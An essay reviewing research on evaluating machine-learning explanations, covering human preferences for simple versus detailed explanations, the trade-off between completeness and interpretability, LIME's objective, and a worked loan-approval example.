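People can't tell whether an explanation is accurate just from how reasonable it looks. An explanation that highlights the animal could be an accurate account of a good model or an inaccurate account of a bad one. If it highlights the snow instead, either the model or the explanation could be at fault.

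Average ratings can favor a useless explanation method over a faithful one. Suppose that 80 of 100 classifiers rely on the animal in a photograph and 20 rely on the background. A method that is always faithful will look reasonable 80 times, while one that simply highlights the animal, without using the classifier, will look reasonable all 100 times. Anyone comparing the two by approval would choose the second method, which would not reveal the 20 bad classifiers.

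This problem arises only because the people judging don't know what the model relies on. LIME's designers avoided it because they had built the snow detector and knew which explanation was correct. Gilpin and colleagues listed revealing a known bias as one way to evaluate an explanation. They also accepted that people could test completeness by using an explanation to predict the model's behaviour. They objected to judging explanations by reasonableness alone, mainly in systems that generate their own explanations.

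Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had already met the same problem with methods that assign credit to pixels. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, they reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method. Some of these tests involved no human judgment, so automating an evaluation doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. One test scrambled the pixels that a method ranked as most important and measured how far the model's score fell, but the score might fall because the model had never seen such an unnatural picture.

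Sundararajan and colleagues responded by setting out conditions that any acceptable method should satisfy. For example, if two inputs differ in a single feature and the model gives them different outputs, the method must give that feature some credit. Researchers can check such a condition mathematically, without asking whether the resulting picture looks sensible.

They also criticised a common test that does rely on human judgment, in which people draw a box around the object in a photograph and researchers calculate how much of the credit assigned by the explanation falls inside it. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their own method highlighted parts of the leaf as well as the insect. This would lower the method's score, even though the leaf may have contributed to the classification.

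Weller made the same point with a photograph of a beagle. An explanation method had cut out the part that it estimated had led a classifier to answer "beagle". Whether the cut-out should have included the dog's legs depends on whether the classifier used them, and a person can't tell that from knowing what beagles look like. Someone who already has good reason to trust the explanation can judge the classifier by comparing the explanation with their own view of what is relevant, but this doesn't test the explanation.

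### Should explanations follow human preferences anyway?

Miller and colleagues summarized the psychological research on explanation. They considered its most important finding to be that people don't judge an explanation mainly by how likely its stated cause is to be true. People also care about whether an explanation is useful and relevant, and they prefer explanations that are simple, cover many events and fit with what they already know. Herman saw such preferences as a source of bias, but Miller and colleagues wanted researchers to learn from these criteria and add them to the objectives of explanation methods.

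They reasoned that an explanation is something one person gives another, and it fails if the other person can't use it. They argued that a simpler explanation, which the user is more likely to understand and accept, may be better for establishing trust "if this is the primary goal". That condition matters because a developer who mainly wants users to trust the model, whether or not it deserves trust, is in a situation very close to the one Lipton described.

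Of the criteria, fitting with what people already know is the most worrying, because it is almost exactly the agreement with expectations that Herman feared. Relevance is much safer. Miller and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones opening a window. "Because he was hot" is a poor answer if the questioner wanted to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. A better answer would explain why he chose the window. It would leave out most of the causes, but everything in it could be true.

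Miller and colleagues also recommended rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, including the rule to say only what you believe. So their idea of a good explanation does include honesty. But they did not discuss what a developer should do when honesty conflicts with the other criteria, which is the case that matters most for Herman's argument.

Herman's own suggestions come surprisingly close to theirs. One was to write users' characteristics explicitly into the formula that a method optimises. As an example, Herman defined *user conviction*, a number from 0 to 1 for how far people trust their own judgment over the explanation. The formula multiplies this number by the sum of the squared differences between what the user expects and what the explanation predicts:

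$$C_{user} \sum_{i} \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, each disagreement adds 1 to the sum. The lender's applicants expect the rule "approve if A". The rule "approve if C" differs from the model in one of the eight cases and from their expectations in four, so its total penalty is 1 + 4*C<sub>user</sub>, where C<sub>user</sub> is user conviction. The rule "approve if A" matches their expectations but differs from the model in three cases, so its total is 3. A lender that wants the lowest total will switch to "approve if A", the less faithful rule, once user conviction rises above 0.5.

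If the lender allows two conditions, it can use "approve if A or C", which differs from the model in one case and from the applicants' expectations in two, for a total of 1 + 2*C<sub>user</sub>. That total is lower than the one for "approve if C" whenever user conviction is above zero, and never higher than the one for "approve if A". The explanation mentions income, as the applicants expected, and is no less faithful to the model than "approve if C".

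## Do people prefer simple explanations to accurate ones?

Gilpin and colleagues objected to judging explanations only by how interpretable people find them, because such judgments "imply a strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions". They cited Herman, but Herman's paper doesn't make that claim. Herman expected people to reward an explanation for resembling their own mistaken picture of the model, "despite the explanation becoming more complex or less faithful".

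Herman describes limiting complexity as one of the most common persuasive treatments. That passage is about what designers do, but a reader could conclude from it that people reward simplicity, which would explain the restatement. Herman also wrote that the best level of complexity may depend on the user's expectations and expertise, which doesn't fit well with a general bias towards simplicity.

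The two claims lead to different predictions. Suppose the lender's applicants believe that the model approves people with both a high income and low debts. The rule "approve if A and B" matches this belief but agrees with the model in only 5 of the 8 cases, while the shorter rule "approve if C" agrees in 7. Applicants will prefer the longer, less faithful rule if Herman is right, but the shorter one if they are only biased towards simplicity, in which case the bias will do no harm.

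The remedies differ too. Researchers could deal with a bias towards simplicity by comparing only explanations of the same length, but that would not help when applicants prefer "approve if A" to "approve if C" because they expect income to matter.

### One disease or two?

Researchers who discuss people's preference for simple explanations often cite Lombrozo's *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007). Lombrozo asked students to play a doctor on the planet Zorg whose alien patient has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation.

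That choice is sensible if the diseases are about equally common, since an alien is then more likely to have one of them than two at once. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, and 250 and 220 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently, about 250 × 220 / 750 = 73 aliens have both of the other two, so the odds favor the two-disease explanation by about 3 to 2. Even so, 61% of the students who saw this version chose the single disease. When the odds were 10 to 1 against the single disease, over a third still chose it. Only 18 students saw each version, so these percentages are rough.

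As a group, the students adjusted to the odds about as much as an ideal reasoner would, but they started as if the single disease were about four times as likely as the numbers implied.

Most of this preference disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for participants. Only 17% chose the single disease when they were told that about 73 aliens had both diseases. When participants were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without being told the 73, 46% chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%. People seem to fall back on simplicity when they don't have, or can't easily work out, a better guide to what is true.

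Users of machine-learning explanations are often in this position, because nobody has told them how faithful the explanation is. Telling applicants how often each rule agrees with the model would plausibly weaken a preference for the simpler rule, as stating the number of aliens did. But Lombrozo's students were explaining symptoms, and a disease that causes symptoms is different from a rule that describes a program.

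Lombrozo also found that a simple explanation can distort what people believe about the evidence. In a third experiment, 108 students saw the aliens' test results one group at a time and later estimated how common each disease was. In the version where the single disease was half as likely as the two-disease alternative, students who had chosen the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, compared with 8% among those who had chosen two diseases. The true figure was about 7%. This supports the worry behind Gilpin's version of the claim, because people who accepted a simple but unlikely explanation also misremembered the facts in its favour.

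The preference depends on the kind of problem, however. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes an experiment in which 544 adults each read one simple and one complex explanation. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects, the arrangement Lombrozo used. It was modest when people compared one cause with two that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

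### Shorter rules are quicker to use

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations that look more like those in machine learning. These were lists of if-then rules about what an alien likes to eat or which medicines it needs. One rule might be that the alien is sad on rainy weekends, and another that a sad alien wants vegetables with candy or spices. Participants saw the rules, the situation and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

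The researchers ran six experiments, three about recipes and three about medicine, and recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk for each. They analysed the answers of the 452 who passed the practice questions. Some participants saw explanations of 2, 6 or 10 lines. Others saw explanations that introduced between one and five new concepts, such as a rule that an alien who is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy". These explanations either defined each concept on its own line or repeated the full condition wherever it was needed. A third group saw explanations that varied in how often they repeated the same conditions.

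Accuracy hardly changed, and few of the differences were statistically significant, but speed changed a lot. The table gives the estimated effects on how long people took on questions they answered correctly and on how they rated the explanation from 1 to 10.

| Change to the explanation | Time, recipes | Time, medicine | Rating, recipes | Rating, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 s | +3.3 s | −0.17 | −0.19 |
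| One more new concept | +8.4 s | +4.6 s | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Full conditions repeated instead of defined on separate lines | −15.3 s | −11.8 s | +0.30 | +0.37 |

Going from 2 lines to 10 added about half a minute per question and lowered the rating by 1.3 to 1.5 points. The ratings in the last row are less certain than the times because they would not pass the researchers' correction for running many tests.

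The last row is evidence against equating simplicity with short, easy steps. People were faster with fewer but more complicated lines, though the researchers had expected them to find it easier when an explanation broke a complicated condition into a definition and a simpler rule.

These results show that people dislike extra work, but they don't show that people would accept a less accurate explanation to avoid it. Narayanan and colleagues wrote all the rules by hand, with no real model behind them, so a short explanation was as accurate as a long one. They also explicitly excluded the use of explanations to persuade, citing Herman.

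Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people, fewer than half of whom met the conditions for inclusion, and added two tasks: forward simulation, and deciding whether a change in the situation would make a recommendation right or wrong. Participants again rated longer explanations as harder to use. They also spent longer on them, although the effect of length on time was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. None of the changes to the explanations significantly affected accuracy.

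Lage and colleagues suggest that pay may help explain why people's ratings followed their speed. Workers who finished sooner earned more per hour, so they may have liked short explanations partly for that reason. A doctor or a loan applicant would not have that incentive, although they might have other reasons to hurry.

### Oversimplifying a music recommender

In an earlier and much smaller experiment, simplifying an explanation did make it less accurate. For *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built a program that recommended songs to 17 people with no background in computer science. The program chose artists by finding Last.fm listeners with similar taste, then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the program had picked each one.

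Kulesza and colleagues varied two qualities of the explanations. *Soundness*, or "nothing but the truth", is how truthful each part of an explanation is. *Completeness*, or "the whole truth", is how much of the system the explanation describes. Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" for accuracy as well, so "coverage" is a clearer name for the second quality.

| Version | Account of how the program chose a song | Coverage |
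|---|---|---|
| Sound and full | A sample of the real decision trees | High |
| Medium | One tree fitted to imitate all 100 | Medium |
| Sound but sparse | A sample of the real decision trees | Low |
| Simplified but full | A one-question tree fitted to imitate all 100 | High |

The versions with high coverage described all 15 similar listeners and included an overview of how the program worked. The sparse version described only five listeners and had no overview.

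To measure understanding, the researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each participant made about the program from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. They had expected people who received the medium version to do best, but most of them scored near the bottom. People who received the sound and full version got three of the four highest scores.

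Accurate detail didn't always help, though. The sound but sparse version produced some of the worst scores. Fewer people understood how the program chose artists when the explanation of its song choices was more sound, perhaps because the complicated sheets about songs took up their attention. Among people who had an overview, those who received the real trees looked at it about half as often as those who received the one-question tree.

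The researchers didn't report how long people took to answer, but they asked whether the explanations were worth the effort. People given high-coverage explanations were the most positive. Those given the simplified but full version rated the benefits relative to the effort more than three times as favourably as people given the medium or sparse versions.

But that simplified version also received the three lowest scores for trust. One participant couldn't understand why it kept using loudness and ignored everything else about the songs. Under Gilpin's version of the claim, we would expect people to reward the one-question tree. Instead, some participants noticed that it left too much out and trusted it less. Only four or five people saw each version, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

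### When people want more detail

In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that people usually rated fuller explanations higher. They studied a system that reasons in logical steps to conclusions such as that a ship is fishing illegally or that heavy fog is coming. The system could shorten its explanation by cutting restatements and trivial logical steps, by cutting the general rules that connected the evidence to the conclusion, or by cutting background knowledge. The researchers analysed answers from 111 people on Mechanical Turk, who compared pairs of explanations and rated each one on five statements.

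Two of the statements were that the explanation "provides sufficient detail" and that it is "complete", so we would expect fuller explanations to do well on those. But they also generally got higher ratings for being understandable, satisfying and trustworthy. Many participants wanted to see the general rules because these showed how the facts fitted together.

But the longest explanations got no better ratings than those without the restatements and trivial steps, and 65% of the people who compared the two said the longer one added no helpful information. One explanation of a predicted heatwave, for example, included the fact that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, which participants considered common sense.

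Five experts with a defence background gave similar answers. They also disliked repetition, but one was glad to see the technical definition of "illegal fishing activities", which can apply even when no fish are involved.

Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences and not how useful the explanations were. This probably explains much of the contrast with the alien rules. Narayanan's participants had to work through the rules to answer each question, so extra lines slowed them down. Blom's participants were judging whether a conclusion had enough support, so an extra line could give them another reason to believe it.

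Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer a psychological theory that fits this contrast. As Blom and colleagues summarise it, people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is likely before they consider the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. Their preference depends on which of these they have most reason to think about. Blom and colleagues also cite Zemla and colleagues, who took explanations from several websites, including a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", and found that people gave higher ratings to the more complex ones.

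In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people used a program that helped them mark arousals in sleep recordings. When asked how much explanation they wanted, six chose "medium", two chose "detailed" and nobody chose "brief".

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared summaries with detailed accounts of the data behind an AI system. Participants preferred the detailed accounts even though these took more mental effort, and reported more trust and a better understanding. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a project page about the same experiment, reports that it had 32 participants and used a system that recommended property, but says that users preferred the summaries. Although the published abstract deserves more weight, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily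 on this result.

Detailed explanations can also persuade people without informing them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments that varied the length of the explanations accompanying language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bussone and colleagues (2015), cited by Narayanan and colleagues, reported a similar finding about software that advises doctors. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short ones reduced both trust and over-reliance.

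If the field selected explanations by how much confidence they inspired, it might end up with long ones. A researcher guarding only against oversimplification would miss this problem.

### Reading too much into an easy explanation

An explanation can be easy to understand and entirely accurate but still leave people with false beliefs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple models that predicted disease risk. The explanations were faithful to the models. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, one that the explanation confirmed or contradicted and one that it gave no information about.

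One explanation was a chart of how heavily the model relied on each of seven measurements, such as glucose and insulin. The chart showed that the model relied most on glucose overall. It did not show whether more insulin would raise or lower someone's predicted risk, so the right answer to a statement about that was "cannot infer".

People understood what the explanations did tell them much better for some kinds than for others:

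- **Decision surface** (a picture of how the prediction changes with two measurements): 85% correct.
- **Feature importance** (the chart just described): 68%.
- **Counterfactual** (a change to the measurements that would alter the prediction): 53%.
- **Model architecture** (the structure of the whole model): 50%.

They did much worse at noticing what was missing. They did best with counterfactual explanations, but even then only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", barely more than the one in three expected from guessing. They did significantly worse with the other three kinds, including the two they understood best and rated easiest. For feature importance and model architecture, people who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits.

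Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that highly comprehensible explanations are more open to misinterpretation. They compared four kinds of explanation, not shorter and longer versions of the same one, and only counterfactuals stood out clearly on the "cannot infer" questions. Model architecture was as hard to understand as counterfactuals, but people were worse at noticing its limits. People who understood more of what the explanations told them were also not significantly worse at recognising what was missing.

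Kulesza and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake with explanations of every length. All 17 participants assumed at some point that the music program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although everyone had a sheet listing all the features it could use. One person had read that sheet several times before asking whether the program used lyrics.

Measuring fidelity would not have revealed any of these mistakes, because the explanations were accurate and the readers added the errors themselves. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and pairing it with a different kind of explanation that fills the gaps. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) questions the first suggestion, because listing everything an explanation leaves out is impractical and a list would help only people who could understand and use it.

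### Which measures and which people?

People most clearly prefer simple explanations when they have to work through them to complete a task. Shorter explanations are quicker to use and get better ratings, at least from online workers who earn more per hour by finishing sooner. When people only rate how satisfying or trustworthy an explanation is, they often prefer more detail, until it becomes repetitive or obvious. The studies included only 13 specialists, who also wanted a fair amount of detail.

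There is much less evidence that people prefer simple explanations to accurate ones. The students Lombrozo tested came closest to showing this preference, but most of them chose the more complex explanation once they knew the relevant number. In the alien-rule experiments, shorter explanations were no less accurate, and in Blom's study they omitted information but contained nothing false. Only Kulesza and colleagues deliberately made an explanation of a real program less truthful by simplifying it, and the participants who trusted their explanations least were among those who received the most simplified version.

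Herman's original claim fits this mixed record better than Gilpin's restatement, because it allows that people may reward complexity as well as simplicity. But none of these experimenters tested it directly. To do so, they would have had to find out what participants already believed about a model, then check whether participants gave higher ratings to explanations that repeated their own mistaken beliefs.

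## Must an explanation give up completeness to be understood?

People can take in only a limited amount of information, even if they have no particular preference for simple explanations. Gilpin and colleagues argued that this makes complex models hard to explain, because the explanations people find easiest to understand often don't help them predict what the model will do.

They proposed two standards for an explanation. *Interpretability* is how well people can understand its description of the system's internals. This depends on the user, since the description has to be simple enough for that person and use words that mean something to them. *Completeness* is how accurately the explanation describes the system's operation. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

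A printout of every parameter and arithmetic operation in an image classifier would be complete but unreadable. The sentence "it looks at the shape of the animal" is easy to understand but little help in predicting what the classifier will do with a blurred photograph. Gilpin and colleagues called it "difficult" for an explanation to be both complete and understandable, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020) reviewed 64 papers in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* and listed the "completeness vs. interpretability dilemma" as one of the field's four main debates.

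Gilpin and colleagues wanted systems to offer more detailed descriptions as well as simple ones, rather than a single compromise. They also wanted researchers to judge a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. A method that gives the best three-word explanations may give poor ten-word ones, which a test at a single length would not reveal.

### LIME's objective

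LIME's designers had already written the trade-off as a formula. To explain a model's output for an input *x*, Ribeiro and colleagues searched for the candidate explanation with the lowest total of two costs:

$$\min_{g \in G} \left[ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *f* is the complex model, *g* is a candidate explanation, and *G* is the family of candidates, such as all weighted sums of words.
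- π<sub>x</sub> measures closeness to *x*. An altered copy of the input at distance *D* gets the weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
- 𝓛 is the loss of local fidelity. For each altered copy, LIME squares the difference between the outputs of *f* and *g* and multiplies it by the copy's weight, then adds up the results.
- Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of words with a nonzero weight.
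- "min" stands for the smallest total that any candidate achieves, and the candidate that achieves it is the explanation.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for explanations of up to *K* words and to infinity for anything longer, so no gain in fidelity could justify going over the limit. Refitting the explanation with *K* set to 1, then 2, then 3, and recording the loss each time gives points on the curve that Gilpin and colleagues had in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues left comparing different values of *K* to later work.

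A gentler penalty grows by a fixed amount with each unit of complexity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the design goal this way, with a weight λ (lambda) on simplicity. A high λ favours short explanations, and lowering it gradually allows longer ones.

### The lender's curve

The lender's model approves a loan if (A and B) or C, where A is a high income, B is low debts and C is a repaid earlier loan. This model is small enough for us to work out the whole curve. We can measure complexity by the number of conditions in the rule, and fidelity by how often the rule agrees with the model across the eight combinations of A, B and C.

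| Conditions allowed | A best rule | Agreement | Applicants it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve everyone | 5 of 8 | All three kinds that the model refuses |
| 1 | Approve if C | 7 of 8 | High income, low debts, no earlier loan |
| 2 | Approve if A or C | 7 of 8 | High income, heavy debts, no earlier loan |
| 3 | Approve if (A and B) or C | 8 of 8 | None |

The first condition removes two errors, the second removes none and the third removes the last one, so the rule with one condition is as faithful as the rule with two. Someone who compared only those two rules would conclude that simplifying a rule loses no fidelity, while someone who compared "approve everyone" with "approve if C" would conclude that it loses a lot.

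Suppose the lender gives each rule a penalty of 1 for each wrong case and λ for each condition. The four rules then total 3, 1 + λ, 1 + 2λ and 3λ. If λ is above 2, approving everyone has the lowest total. Between 0.5 and 2, "approve if C" does, and below 0.5, the full rule does. The two-condition rule never has the lowest total, because its second condition adds to the penalty without removing an error.

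The one remaining error in "approve if C" would mislead a person with a high income and low debts who has never borrowed from this lender. They would conclude that applying was pointless, although the model would approve the loan. The rule "approve if A or C" has the same fidelity and is right about this person, but it would wrongly encourage an otherwise identical applicant with heavy debts.

The one case in eight that "approve if C" gets wrong may also cover many people. In the earlier example's uneven mix of applicants, half have high incomes, nine in ten have low debts and one in ten has repaid a loan. The first-time borrowers whom the rule gets wrong make up 40.5% of all applicants in that mix.

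*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *homogeneity* for whether a quality such as fidelity is the same for different groups. "Approve if C" does badly by this standard because it is right about all four kinds of applicant with an earlier loan but only three of the four kinds without one. A lender that reported only the average would hide this difference.

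### Accuracy, coverage and the whole truth

Subhash and colleagues complained that researchers use one term for several properties and several terms for one property. Gilpin and colleagues, for example, define "completeness" as accuracy, but their remark about anticipating behaviour "in more situations" also brings in coverage. Kulesza and colleagues kept coverage (the "whole truth") separate from accuracy ("nothing but the truth"). Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, likewise separate fidelity from *broadness*, which is how generally an explanation applies.

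The difference matters even for a rule as short as "approve if C". Applicants may take it to mean only that everyone who has repaid an earlier loan gets approval. That is always true, but it covers just four of the eight cases, so the other applicants have to guess. If applicants also take it to mean that nobody else gets approval, the rule covers all eight cases but is wrong about one. The lender could remove the error without adding a condition by saying that the rule doesn't apply to first-time borrowers.

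Whether that would be an improvement depends on how people want to use the explanation. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a list of changes that would get someone a loan. Every item has to work, because the applicant may act on it. A scientist using a model to look for interactions between proteins may prefer a longer list with some mistakes, because the scientist can rule out false leads but may never discover a real interaction that the explanation omitted.

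No rule with fewer than three conditions can cover every applicant and be right about all of them. So there is still a trade-off, but a less complete explanation doesn't have to contain anything false.

### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should avoid the problem in important decisions by using a model they can read. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from it. In Rudin's view, a post-hoc explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. If a surrogate model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell in which cases.

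Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that a three-rule model, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. A court that switched to it would let defendants read the entire model without losing predictive accuracy.

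The claim that post-hoc explanations must be wrong is too strong, however. Suppose the lender's model were a network with a thousand weights that happened to give the same answers as "(A and B) or C". The three-condition rule would then be far simpler than the network and agree with it every time. (Rudin could reasonably answer that the lender should now throw the network away and use the rule.)

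Rao (2025) proves a more careful version in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs, and shows that any substantially simpler explanation must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, its own program would reproduce the model, so the model could not have been more complex. By this measure, the lender's network is as simple as the rule, however many weights it has.

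The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an input that nobody will ever submit. Program length is also a poor guide to human effort, since a short program can be very hard to follow. Rao adds a law of diminishing returns: beyond some threshold, each extra unit of complexity reduces the error by no more than the one before. But that threshold could be the point where the explanation can be as complex as the model and the error is already zero, so the law doesn't rule out flat stretches and sudden drops in error before then.

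Rudin's argument is strongest for data that consist of meaningful quantities, such as ages, debts and numbers of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Rudin accepts that deep networks have large advantages for photographs, where interpretability is much harder to define, though some forms of it may still be possible without losing accuracy. Rudin also allows that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, but reports never having encountered such a problem.

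Language models are a harder test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Before it chooses its output, it passes its internal state through a layer of concepts that people can name. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The penalty for adding the concept layer also stayed roughly constant as computing power increased a thousandfold.

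This is good evidence against the assumption that an interpretable language model must be far less capable. But the exact breakdown of an output starts at the concept layer, so it doesn't cover how a large network calculates which concepts apply. The concept library also has more than 33,000 entries, so people may need a summary even of the readable part.

### Explaining less of the model

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to explain only some of the model's behaviour. LIME's objective, for example, measures fidelity only near one input. If the lender explains its model only for people without an earlier loan, the rule "approve if A and B" is right in all four cases. For people who have repaid a loan, "approve everyone" is always right. Both rules are shorter than the full one.

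Rao proves that, under the same limit on complexity, the best local explanation never has a larger worst-case error than the best global one, because any global explanation can also serve as a local one.

Narrowing an explanation's scope still reduces completeness as Gilpin and colleagues define it, because people can anticipate the model's behaviour in fewer situations. This does little harm if they know where the explanation stops applying, as the lender's applicants would. LIME's list of word weights doesn't show where that is. Ribeiro and colleagues warned when they introduced LIME that features that matter near one input may not matter to the model as a whole.

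Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, attach an error rate to a short, incomplete explanation. In their invented example, it might take six facts about a loan applicant to guarantee that the model would approve them whatever else was true. With a limit of two facts, the applicant is given only their income and debt ratio as the reason, and learns that the model would refuse 2% of the people who match on both.

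Koriche and colleagues also found that a local explanation can be wrong about the input it is supposed to explain. In their tests, LIME's surrogate systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for that input, because LIME fits the surrogate to all the nearby copies without requiring it to match the original. Their own method requires an exact match on the original. This sometimes made it fit the nearby copies less well than LIME did, but it had a lower error rate on the original input.

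Making the neighbourhood smaller doesn't always help either. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that LIME's surrogate may break down when σ gets close to zero. This is probably because the altered copies then have hardly any weight, which leaves LIME almost nothing to learn from. Under LIME's weighting formula, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of about 0.37 when σ is 0.5, but less than a ten-billionth when σ is 0.1.

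An explanation can also be complete about a single property of the model. Gilpin and colleagues proposed this, although people who cite their trade-off rarely mention it. They describe a test of Concept Activation Vectors, a method for detecting whether a network responds to a concept that people can name. Researchers trained several versions of a network on photographs with a class name written across them, and varied how often the name was correct. They could determine independently which versions relied on the writing, then check whether the method's results matched.

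"This network relies on the caption" is short and can be entirely accurate about the one thing an auditor wants to know, but somebody has to think to ask about captions. The question also needs careful wording. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Because age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, a rule based on race could imitate the model's predictions fairly well. An auditor who was correctly told that the model does not use race could therefore wrongly conclude that its predictions do not differ by race, a claim that is just as easy to understand.

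### Simple and unfaithful for no gain

A trade-off justifies a less faithful explanation only if the user gets something in return. Suppose a lender can choose between two explanations, "approve if A" and "approve if C", which are equally short, but the second is more faithful. The lender can't justify choosing the first by saying that it is hard to be both simple and accurate.

Real methods can fall short of the curve unintentionally, for example because their vocabulary is unsuitable. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by listing the patches that mattered, and no list of patches can express that the whole picture is brown. The explanation "because it is in sepia" would be both shorter and more accurate than such a list.

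Another cause is the fitting procedure. A higher limit on complexity can't make the best available explanation worse, since all the shorter ones remain available. But *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which measured fidelity at different limits on five datasets, found that some surrogates became less faithful when they could use more features. Overfitting is a likely reason, because the researchers tested these surrogates on examples they had not used for fitting. A third cause is the difficulty of the search. Koriche and colleagues proved that finding the best explanation of their kind for a neural network is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods have to approximate it.

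Researchers may not notice that an explanation has got worse, because the usual score can improve at the same time. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez applied LIME to a small decision tree that identified which of 12 copyists had written part of the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript. They could read the tree, so they knew what a correct explanation looked like. With the original data, LIME ranked the right features highest, although its score for how well it fitted the tree locally was only 0.13 out of 1. When they overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, the score rose to 0.39, but LIME made mistakes about which features counted for and against the answer. This was one prediction by one tree, but it shows that a higher score doesn't guarantee a more accurate explanation.

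### How much does simplicity cost?

For a given model, scope and vocabulary, the best short explanation can't be more faithful than the best long one. None of these objections refutes that part of the trade-off. But how much fidelity a shorter explanation loses has to be measured for each kind of model.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure this trade-off for saliency maps. They scored each map's complexity by how much fine detail it contained, and its unfaithfulness by how far its complexity differed from that of the plain gradient, the most basic kind of saliency map. For one image classifier, the plain gradient had a complexity of 0.390. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many noisy copies of a picture, had a complexity of 0.286 and therefore an unfaithfulness of 0.104.

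That looks like a neat exchange only because of how the terms are defined. The gap is 0.390 minus 0.286, so any smoothing of the map counts as an equal loss of faithfulness. A completely different map with the right amount of grain would have no gap.

Their other results are more informative. When they trained the classifier with a smoother mathematical function in place of the usual sharp-cornered one, the complexity of the plain gradient fell to 0.202. No gap arose, because they had simplified the explanation by changing the model, much as Rudin recommends, and had not altered the map. But they capped the accuracy at which training stopped, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smoother network could match the ordinary one's best accuracy. For ResNet-50, two popular methods produced maps that were grainier than the plain gradient and also differed from it, so they did worse on both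 measures.

A complex model doesn't always need a much longer explanation. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) looked for the simplest texts that would faithfully convey mathematical formulas with 3 to 17 parts. Formulas with more parts tended to need more complex texts, but the correlation was only 0.28, so formula size accounted for about 8% of the variation in text complexity. The range of formula sizes was narrow, and the link might be stronger for larger formulas.

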